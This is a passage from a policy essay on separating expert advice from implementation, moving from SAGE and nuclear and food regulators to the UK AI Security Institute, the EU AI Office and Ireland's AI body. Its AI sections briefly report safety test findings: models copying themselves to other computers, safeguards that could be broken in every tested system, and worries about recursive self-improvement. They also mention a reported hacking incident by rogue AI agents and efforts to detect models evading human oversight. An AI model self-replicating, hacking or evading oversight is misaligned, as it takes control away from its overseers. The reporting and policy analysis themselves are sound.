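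Her recommendation is compatible with her criticism of the Scottish arrangements, because a medical adviser can be independent of a department's management and still stay informed about hospitals by talking regularly to the people who run its services.

Public Health England combined advice with operational work, and Hallett found that it struggled to do both. The agency's budget for 2019/20 was £287 million, while the government allocated £37 billion to NHS Test and Trace. Given that gap, blaming the agency's difficulties on its combination of roles would be unfair.

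#### Missing economic advice

SAGE's remit did not cover the economic effects of the virus or of restrictions. Ministers relied mainly on the Treasury for advice on those. In June 2020, officials discussed setting up an economic equivalent of SAGE, but they dropped the idea because they believed the Treasury already had the expertise.

Hallett found this confidence misplaced. In September 2020 the Treasury prepared a paper for the Chancellor on a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. The paper described the likely economic effects as "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but it did not analyse what would happen to the economy without the lockdown. More infections would also have had economic costs, so the Chancellor could not use the paper to compare the two options.

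The Treasury's chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, said that uncertainty about the virus and people's behaviour made reliable prediction very difficult. That is a fair reason not to give exact figures, but a weaker one for leaving out the alternative altogether, since the paper could have given a rough range or set out the main assumptions.

The paper was written by staff of the department that would have to pay for any support during a lockdown. Working close to implementation had not given them a usable model, and they had an interest in the answer. Similarly, in AI policy, a ministry that wants more investment should not be the only body estimating what safety rules would cost.

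#### Membership and responsibility

SAGE had no systematic way of finding a diverse group of experts when it began. Vallance acknowledged that it tended to appoint people already "known". One participant said modellers from two London universities dominated the modelling group and a wider range of experts would have made its advice more robust. Whitty warned that adding every possible interest would have left less time to debate the science. Hallett accepted that risk but wanted an openly recruited register of experts that the government could use in an emergency.

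In its response, the UK Government (2026) said that it already had a register for SAGE and that during 2026 it would update how it selects experts. It described open calls for applications as a "longer-term ambition" because they might be expensive to run. Officials could therefore continue to ask people they already know for some time.

Ministers also blurred who was responsible for decisions. They used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Vallance later said the phrase "elided the advice with the policy". SAGE had no power to impose a lockdown, but the public could easily have thought it did. Putting advisers in a separate body doesn't make ministers accept responsibility for what they decide.

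### Separating services from ministries

There is more quantitative evidence on a related reform, the transfer of public services to semi-autonomous agencies. The UK's "Next Steps" programme, which critics have linked to operational disconnect, began in 1988 under Margaret Thatcher. Chief executives ran services such as benefit payments through the new agencies, and supporters expected managers to perform better with more freedom. Ministers kept control of policy, and the officials who advised them on it stayed in the ministries, so the reform put some distance between advice and implementation.

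In *Agencification and Public Sector Performance*, Overman and van Thiel (2016) compared 20 countries to see whether moving tasks to agencies had improved public services. They used a range of indicators for the whole public sector and found a negative overall effect on both output and efficiency. In their view, this refutes the economic case for agencies.

The result is good evidence against assuming that agencies generally improve performance. It doesn't show that any particular agency made things worse, because a comparison of 20 countries can't easily separate the effect of agencies from other differences between governments. A country might create agencies to fix poor services, and the agencies would then look like the cause of the problem. Output and efficiency are also poor measures of an advisory body, which could produce twice as many reports without giving better advice.

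Cingolani and Fazekas (2020), in *The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending*, reached a more favourable result with a different method. They studied Germany, Spain and the UK from 2006 to 2016, using administrative data and quasi-experimental methods, which are designed to isolate a reform's effect without assigning it at random. Value for money improved by 2.8% on average, or €1.7 billion over the decade, but the effects varied between countries and outcomes. The data begin 18 years after Next Steps, so the results don't show whether the original programme worked.

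The two findings may be compatible. Dan notes in a review of European evidence that the original case for agencies focused on what each organisation produced and left out coordination between them. An agency might buy services more cheaply while its parent ministry spends more time coordinating with it. A study of spending would record the saving, while a national comparison might detect the extra work in other parts of government. This is only a possible explanation, but anyone judging an AI body should count the time other departments spend dealing with it.

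Separate agencies can also change who gets the blame. *Autonomous Agencies, Happy Citizens?* (Overman 2017) used surveys on tax and police services in 15 countries. It found no support for two theories, based on responsiveness and credible commitments, of why agencies might make citizens more satisfied. In countries that had delegated tax services, though, dissatisfied users blamed the agency and were less unhappy with the government. A minister might therefore favour a separate AI body partly because it would take the blame for failures.

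### What the cases jointly show

The cases aren't a fair test of separated advice against combined advice, because the reforms differed in what they moved and came with other changes.

| Case | Main change | Other influences on the result | Bearing on advice versus implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1974 | Promotion separated from regulation | Merger of energy research; transfer of the laboratories | Low; both successors implemented policy |
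| Reactor safeguards committee, 1957 | Statutory footing for existing advisers | Public hearings and published reports | High |
| Food Standards Agency, 2000 | Food safety moved out of the farm ministry | Controls already in place on BSE | Medium; advice and enforcement stayed together |
| European Food Safety Authority, 2002 | Assessment separated from decisions | Wider reform of EU food law | High |
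| SAGE, 2020–2022 | None at first; closer contact with officials later | A new virus and repeated changes to ministerial committees | High |
| Next Steps, from 1988 | Services separated from policymaking | Changes in management and budgets | Medium; the policymakers were officials, not outside advisers |

The case for separation is strongest where the same people would otherwise both promote something and judge its safety. The AEC had this conflict, and Southwood believed the farm ministry did too. Moving the safety work elsewhere removes a clear incentive to play down risks, even if we can't tell from later accident rates how much difference it made.

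The case for keeping advisers away from people who deliver policy is much weaker. SEAC misunderstood slaughterhouses, and SAGE's modellers misjudged what ministers would consider. Better contact could have corrected both mistakes while leaving the advisers free to reach unwelcome conclusions. But contact alone isn't enough. The Treasury's paper on the circuit breaker was written inside government and still gave the Chancellor an incomplete comparison.

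Two problems prevent a firmer verdict. Governments usually reorganise after a crisis, when they are also spending more money, writing new rules and paying closer attention, so conditions may improve whichever structure they choose. Nuclear accidents and new epidemics are also rare, so a decade without one is weak evidence that the new structure works.

Public inquiries, like King and Crewe's book, look only at failures. Many witnesses have reputations to protect, and everyone already knows how events turned out. A designer can therefore trust a documented misunderstanding, such as the one over spinal cords, more than a claim that a particular organisation chart would have prevented the whole crisis.

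## Setting up a technical institute that tests and advises but does not regulate

AISI has tested frontier AI models for the British government since November 2023 without any power to regulate them. Its first three years show how a government benefits from such an institute and how easily a minister or a company can take away some of those benefits.

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. The companies whose models AISI tests therefore helped convince the government that it needed such a body.

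### How ministers designed it

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as "like a startup in the government", with the authority of the state and the agility of a private company. When it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a minister answered for its work and the department controlled its budget. It has been part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, since July 2026, although its website still named DSIT at the end of November.

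Because AISI has no statute, ministers could open it without waiting for Parliament, and they can rename, move or close it in the same way.

Developers voluntarily sign agreements with AISI and let it examine their models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that in May 2024 a committee of MPs complained that some developers had not given the institute access. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

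The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a mandate to inform policy, which ministers decide, and it keeps policy recommendations out of its main publication. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. In one test, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This finding is useful to a minister considering whether to restrict access to such models, but writing a feasible protocol is easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. AISI also found that success rates on its self-replication tests, which measure whether a model can copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though it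 had seen no evidence of models trying this spontaneously.

The report doesn't compare named models or developers. AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, though some systems were much harder to break than others. A hospital choosing between two products can't learn from the report which has the stronger safeguards. Companies would probably be slower to share their models with testers who published rankings.

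Ministers can still choose how to present the findings. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the press release for the report, repeated that every system remained vulnerable and then said that "huge strides are being made". The release alone gives a more optimistic impression than the results do.

### What the government gained

The clearest gain is speed. AISI began testing models the month Sunak announced it, and it might not exist yet if it had needed a place in Labour's planned AI bill. The party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. More than a year later, LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had not introduced a bill. It still had not done so in September 2026, according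 to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

Ministers can also use its findings quickly. On 15 April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models could do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. The announcement of the letter, WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), cites AISI's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that month. AISI tested the model, but the ministers issued the advice to business and took responsibility for it.

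This speed is valuable because AI advances quickly. The December trends report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had put the doubling time at under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. A minister relying on the December report would have had an outdated estimate within about two months.

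The startup model also helped AISI hire people from AI companies and from government, including an interim director who had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ.

It's harder to say how much the companies cooperate because the institute can't regulate them. A company has less to fear from a tester that can't fine it, but it may also be cooperating to avoid stricter rules, as Araujo and colleagues suggested. In August 2026 Narayan said ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. A non-regulatory institute may therefore depend on companies believing that regulation is still possible.

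### What ministers can change

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a security conference in Munich that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

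Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. They were partly right, since the institute went on studying some effects on society, and its December report covers political persuasion and people's use of AI for emotional support. But the 2023 founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had listed biased advice from chatbots among the harms that concerned the government, so a minister had removed a subject from the institute's remit by announcing it in a speech. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle presents the change as a way to keep scientists out of politics, saying they should not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". That is a reasonable argument for a narrow mandate, but a different minister could use the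 same freedom to remove a subject because the findings were embarrassing.

The same DSIT announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to use AI for economic growth. DSIT was partnering with a company whose models its own institute tested, a milder form of the conflict that led Congress to split the US Atomic Energy Commission. There's no evidence that this conflict softened any test result.

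AISI's move to the Cabinet Office did not end this conflict, because it brought the institute closer to the people promoting AI as well as to the Prime Minister. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the central office that serves him also gained an AI Taskforce, whose job includes unlocking AI's opportunities for growth.

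Reorganising also takes time. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The Record reported that Burnham also moved cyber policy to a different ministry, separating it from AI security work for the first time. This means more coordination between ministries for an institute that spends much of its effort on hacking.

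### What companies can withhold

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first letting AISI test it, although it had given access to similar bodies in the United States. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times that the exclusion pointed to a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

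The opposition politician Ed Davey raised the report in Parliament on 9 September. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week (both reported in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, gave a fuller answer in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. AISI had apparently done nothing to provoke the refusal, so it could have done little to prevent it.

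Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its account. AISI's spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, but did not say whether it had the models.

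In October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name all of them. When asked about access, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The interruption seems to have been short, but a few weeks matter when AISI is meant to test models before their public release. AISI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of which models it has and has not tested before release. Companies might dislike this, but Parliament could learn about refusals from AISI instead of from newspapers.

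### The letter to the Prime Minister

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) shows how a technical institute can advise the head of government. In it, AISI's directors wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable system, which then builds the next. The letter is dated 29 November 2026, and AISI published it the next day.

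Inc. Russia reports that the directors drew on AISI's own three years of research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers. At Anthropic, Claude models under human supervision did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was managing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Anthropic had not seen AI develop a new model without human involvement.

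Even without full automation, if AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking. Errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may find out late.

The directors acknowledged that many of the figures came from the companies' own assessments and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Their main conclusion was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability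 to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain" about this.

Burnham received the letter over the weekend. On Monday 30 November he read passages from it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* records that he included the words "highly uncertain". 10 Downing Street's press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, omits those words and quotes him as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". A Prime Minister may draw a stronger conclusion than his advisers, but readers need the original letter to see that he has done so. They have it because Burnham asked AISI to publish it, which he might not have done with a letter that criticised his own policy.

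Burnham also told the MPs that he would chair a new Cabinet committee to pursue AI's opportunities while managing it safely. The timing suggests a connection with the letter, but 10 Downing Street doesn't claim one, and Burnham had other reasons to act. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the date on the letter. A cyberattack had forced part of the Department for Work and Pensions offline the previous week, and he thought AI tools had enabled it. The letter gave him language and evidence, but nobody outside his office can say whether he would have created the committee without it.

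AISI next plans to go beyond measurement and draft voluntary industry standards on monitoring advanced models, making automated research more transparent and managing risk. Burnham also wants it to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. If a future regulator makes such standards compulsory, AISI may be testing companies against rules it wrote, and it would then need outsiders to judge whether those rules are good.

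### Jade Leung's two posts

AISI had another route to the Prime Minister besides the directors' letter. In August 2025, Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, made Jade Leung his AI adviser while she was AISI's chief technology officer. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) says that she would split her time between AISI and 10 Downing Street and report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. Her job as adviser was to help the country benefit from AI and prepare for its effects.

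A Prime Minister with such an adviser can ask what a test result means and get an answer the same day from someone who knows how the test works. She can also tell the testers what ministers are trying to decide, something SAGE's scientists often didn't know.

But the Prime Minister may not know whether he is hearing AISI's finding or Leung's own policy opinion. AISI's staff might also hesitate to publish a result that contradicts what their technology chief has told the Prime Minister. Nothing suggests that either problem occurred. Leung's position was less awkward than that of Northern Ireland's Chief Medical Officer, because AISI had no public service to run.

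In September 2026, Jade Leung became Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* says the taskforce exists for "the direction and implementation" of the government's AI strategy and leads the public sector's adoption of AI. Leung now holds a senior post in the body that assesses the risks and also advises the unit that carries out the policy.

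A government that wants this kind of access can limit the confusion by having the adviser state in writing when she speaks for the institute. It should also give the institute's director a separate route to the Prime Minister. AISI evidently had such a route, since the November letter came from the two directors.

### Giving the tests legal force

Parliamentary committees proposed two different reforms in the autumn of 2026. The Commons business committee published *Guardrails for Growth* in November. According to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the report proposes that ministers decide what risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate statutory regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training, block a release or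 suspend a service. Its powers would apply while a company was still developing a system, which matters if companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

The plan applies the Red Book's distinction between assessment and management, but the regulator would need its own scientists and would compete with AISI for them.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, had reported in September. It wants a single independent oversight body, set up by statute, to receive complaints, write codes of practice and impose sanctions on AI providers. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the proposed law would cover the whole supply chain, with lighter duties for low-risk systems and bans on some uses, such as inappropriate profiling. The law would return to public oversight the kind of harm that Kyle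 removed from AISI's remit, and people would know where to take complaints. But a body with so much to cover might give less attention to frontier models, which need expensive testing and affect few people until something goes badly wrong.

LabourList's article suggested a simpler change in 2025, which was to make AISI itself the regulator because it already has the expertise.

| Arrangement | Who could compel a company | What it would cover | Main difficulty |
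|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | Nobody, when it comes to testing before release | The most serious risks from frontier models | Access can stop at a company's or the US government's wish |
| Commons business committee | A new regulator, using AISI's evidence | High-risk systems, during development and after release | Two bodies compete for the same experts |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | One statutory oversight body | The whole AI supply chain | Frontier testing competes with many other duties |
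| LabourList | AISI | The most powerful systems | Companies may tell the testers less |

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that testers and regulators should be able to demand access to a model, and that regulators should be able to stop the release of a product that looks unsafe. Without these powers, a company can refuse a test or ignore the result. The Mythos 5.1 episode supports the argument for the power to demand access. There is less evidence on the power to stop a release, because no public case shows a company releasing a model against AISI's findings, and AISI doesn't judge whether a model is safe to release.

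Ministers have neither ruled out legislation nor committed to it. Narayan's August statement came before both reports, so it isn't a reply to either. On 30 November Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The measures he listed that day did not include a power to require it.

A legal right of access would help, but it would not remove the dependence on the United States. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. A company could respond by releasing its models later in Britain than elsewhere, and the White House could still ask it to wait. British law would also be hard to apply to a model that an American company used only inside its own laboratories.

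Parliament could pass a much shorter law without first deciding who should regulate AI. The law could fix AISI's remit, give it the right to publish its findings and require it to report to Parliament. That last duty would have been useful in 2026. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that the business committee had waited almost two months for AISI to confirm a meeting requested in July. Under such a law, a minister could no longer change AISI's remit in a speech, though AISI would still have no power over companies.

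## Setting up a regulator with scientific advisers attached

The European Union has given its AI regulator the legal powers that the UK's testers lack. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents from companies that develop general-purpose AI models, test the models itself and fine companies that break the AI Act. It also has a panel of 60 outside scientists, who can warn it about a dangerous model without being asked.

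The Commission began to use these powers within a month. On 29 August its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some, it asked developers how they secure their models, who tests them independently and how they monitor them after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. A developer that gives a false or incomplete answer risks a fine. AISI could not make requests backed by fines when Anthropic left it out of the testing of Mythos 5.1.

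### Who may do what

The AI Office is part of DG CNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy. The AI Act defines the office as a function of the Commission, so a legal duty on either applies to both. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that the office does not issue binding decisions itself, but prepares them for the Commission to adopt. The same officials therefore advise on enforcement and carry it out.

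National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. The AI Office also supervises systems that a developer builds on its own model. A 2026 amendment, in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), extends this to systems built by another company in the same group.

| Body | Members | Who chooses them | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission staff | The Commission | Investigate, test models, prepare fines | Adopt binding decisions itself |
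| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | The Commission, after an open call | Advise, issue alerts, ask for company documents | Open an investigation |
| Advisory Forum | 174 stakeholders and five permanent members | The Commission | Give opinions when the Commission or the Board asks | Issue alerts |
| AI Board | One representative per member state | Each government | Advise and coordinate | Overrule a national regulator |

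The Advisory Forum gives companies, civil society groups and universities a formal role. Under the European Commission's *Article 67*, its membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and small and larger companies. Members serve two-year terms, elect two co-chairs and publish an annual report. The Commission chose them from more than 700 applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. The law requires only two meetings a year, so a forum this large will have to do most of its work in subgroups.

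National representatives serve on the AI Board for three-year terms, renewable once. The AI Office attends without a vote but provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda, as the European Commission's *Article 65* sets out. Novelli and colleagues regret that the Board can't settle disputes between national regulators. Its counterpart in data protection has the power to settle such disputes, and has had to deal with contentious Irish decisions about big technology companies.

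### Choosing the scientists

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The Commission should appoint one to three nationals of each EU country, and the same for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It can depart from this if no qualified person applies or if the panel would otherwise lack necessary expertise. This exception is sensible because experts in frontier AI aren't spread evenly across Europe.

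At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 11 members from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum, including members from Canada, China and the United States.

During their two-year term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare any interest that others might reasonably see as a problem, including their close relatives' interests. The AI Act also forbids them to take instructions from anyone. But the ban on jobs and contracts covers only the term, so a member could have left an AI company the month before it began or join one the month after it ends.

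The Commission controls much of how the panel works. It appoints the chair on the members' recommendation and decides whether to renew members' terms. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members are paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they aren't paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, even though their independence is most useful then.

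One member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, also has a post in the AI Office. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that he has become its Lead Scientific Adviser, and he was still on the panel's list in November. His position resembles Jade Leung's in the UK. The panel could limit confusion between his two roles by having him abstain from votes on alerts.

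### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the panel to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 90* gives the grounds for one, and the implementing regulation sets out most of the procedure.

1. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. A model normally meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.
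2. Members may start preparing an alert whenever they choose. If they need a company's documents for a task, the rapporteur, the member in charge of it, can ask the AI Office to obtain them. A third of the panel, or 20 members, must support the request.
3. A majority of the panel, at least 31 members if all 60 seats are filled, must vote for the alert. It has to give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the company.
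4. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. It can ask for more information, and the two weeks run only from the day it has a complete alert.
5. The office then closes the alert or takes action. It can demand information, evaluate the model or ask the developer to reduce the risk. It must inform the AI Board before it acts, and three panel members then advise the Commission on the measure.

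An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

The AI Office must consider an alert but doesn't have to agree with it. That is reasonable, because the scientists could be wrong and the Commission may have to defend its decision in court. The European Commission's regulation also lets the office close an alert without giving the panel reasons, which is harder to justify. The office must give the panel reasons if it refuses a request for company documents.

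The regulation also doesn't specify whether alerts will be made public. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but alerts aren't on that list. Thirty-one scientists could conclude that a model is dangerous without anyone outside the Commission finding out. The Commission could publish a short notice of each alert and of its own response, leaving out anything confidential.

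The panel's limited access to evidence is a further weakness. Only the rapporteur and two other members working on the task may see documents that the office obtains from a company, and only for a limited time. The other members would have to rely on those three when they vote. The restriction protects trade secrets, but cautious scientists may be unwilling to accuse a company on evidence they haven't seen.

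### No public alert so far

No qualified alert had become public by early November 2026, but the panel that issues them had been in place for only five months. In mid-2025 MLex reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts to investigate models during the year before its enforcement powers began. The Commission opened its call for experts in June 2025 but did not appoint them until 1 June 2026, two months before the powers took effect. A government that makes its regulator depend on a panel's warnings should appoint the panel before the regulator needs them.

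On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of AI models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement. The European Commission's page on the panel, dated 5 November, mentions the meeting but no alert.

The power to issue alerts could still be useful if a company kept quiet about a problem and a panel member noticed it from outside. An alert would have added little in July. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about hacking by their own models before the news became public.

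The Commission can also pay contractors for advice. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired several outside specialists, including METR, a US non-profit that tests frontier models, to help detect signs that models are evading human oversight. A contractor may do the technical work faster than a part-time panel, but it normally answers only the questions in its contract. The panel can raise risks that the Commission hasn't thought of or would prefer not to examine.

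### Who wrote the code of practice

The AI Act describes developers' duties in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice turns them into specific steps. Independent experts wrote the code through a public consultation, according to the news site Arab48, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant for developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code.

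Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, could comment on successive drafts. The Commission and the AI Board then assessed the finished text and declared it adequate on 1 August 2025.

This separated advice from decision on paper, but the separation was weaker in practice because the AI Office organised the drafting and would later enforce the Act. The timing also left the Commission little choice but to approve the code. Developers' duties began on 2 August, the day after the adequacy decision, so rejecting the code would have left companies without the guidance they were expecting. A deadline like this gives drafters more influence than their formal role suggests. The Commission could have kept more freedom to reject the code by setting aside several months between the final draft and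 the start of the duties.

Both industry and civil society criticised the result. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that developers had privileged access to the chairs through dedicated workshops.

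Both complaints can be right. Drafters need to hear from developers about what is technically possible, but in private workshops other participants can't correct a company's claims about what would be too difficult. Publishing the companies' objections and the chairs' replies would have kept the technical advice while exposing the lobbying.

Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who each chaired a working group that drafted the code, now sit on the Scientific Panel, which advises on enforcement. They know better than most what the code was meant to achieve. But if a developer follows the code and its model still proves dangerous, they'll have to judge the consequences of their own work.

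### Whether to merge the advisers

All these bodies take time to run, and their tasks overlap. Novelli and colleagues proposed merging the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum, so that scientists, companies and civil society groups could discuss a problem together before anyone gave advice. Subcommittees would preserve specialist knowledge. If the two bodies could not be merged, they suggested clearer boundaries between them and a joint annual report. They did not want to merge the AI Office and the Board, because member states need their own political representation.

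Their article appeared in September 2024, before the Commission had appointed either body, so the duplication it describes is a prediction. It does identify a real gap, since the panel advises the AI Office and reaches the Board only indirectly. The Board could close this gap without a merger because it is already allowed to invite experts to its meetings.

A merger would also put the forum's AI company employees on the body that issues warnings about their companies' models. The merged body could let only its independent members vote on alerts, but this would in effect recreate the panel inside a bigger organisation. The joint report seems better because it would reveal repeated work while leaving the alerts to people without a commercial interest.

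Regulators' roles overlap too. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT on its own, and other national authorities didn't follow. Novelli and colleagues suggest a coordination hub where all the European bodies concerned with AI could make decisions together. A hub might prevent contradictory orders, but it would need staff and add meetings, so it should replace some existing ones.

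### An office inside the Commission

Keeping the AI Office inside the Commission also exposes it to political pressure. DG CNECT's management plan guides the office's priorities and resources. The decision that created the office also gives it the task of helping society and the economy benefit from AI and supporting European competitiveness. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly combined promotion with regulation, though the AI Office's main job is to apply the Act.

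The Commission also faces pressure over trade. It negotiates trade agreements for the whole EU, and many of the developers it supervises are American. In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to US technology companies. An official who wants to avoid a tariff has a reason to delay a fine, even if the case for the fine is strong.

Outsiders would have difficulty finding out whether this had happened. EU rules on access to documents let institutions withhold records to protect commercial interests. Novelli and colleagues want this exception interpreted more narrowly for the AI Office.

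Another option is to turn the office into a separate agency with its own legal identity, like the European Food Safety Authority. It could then adopt binding decisions with some independence from the Commission's political agenda. But it might lose touch with the rest of the EU's institutions, or limit its workload by deciding that AI built into other products was not its concern. Research on existing EU agencies suggests that they stay close to the Commission departments they work with, so the new agency may be both less isolated and less independent than expected.

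A separate agency couldn't stop legislators from changing the rules. In 2026 EU legislators postponed the rules for most high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and an agency would have had to accept that. An agency would make more difference in individual cases, because without one, an official would have to recommend a fine to an institution that is also negotiating over tariffs.

### Ireland's combined office

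Ireland's AI Office, set up in the summer of 2026, both coordinates the application of the AI Act and is meant to "drive AI innovation and adoption across Ireland", according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*. The chair, Mary Doyle, is a former senior civil servant. The other six board members include an official from the enterprise ministry, a board member of the state's business development agency, two academics, and executives responsible for AI at Shutterstock and the fund services company Carne.

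When one office both regulates AI and helps organizations adopt it, the staff who help a hospital or a small company will hear which rules it can't follow, and can tell their colleagues who work on regulation. A separate regulator might learn this only after its first inspections.

But the office may also find it awkward to support action against a company it has just praised as a success. The Irish office has fewer chances to do harm this way than the US Atomic Energy Commission had, because it mainly coordinates other Irish regulators. The European Commission also supervises general-purpose models directly, so Irish regulators don't decide whether the biggest American developers have made their models safe.

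The office is too new to have a record on enforcement. Its first test will come when a regulator wants to act against a company or public service that the office has encouraged to use AI. Until then, the board could reduce the conflict between promoting AI and regulating it by giving the regulatory work its own head and budget, and by keeping adoption targets out of that person's performance review. It could also publish any case in which the office advised another regulator to delay or drop enforcement.

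## Appointing an outside panel or council

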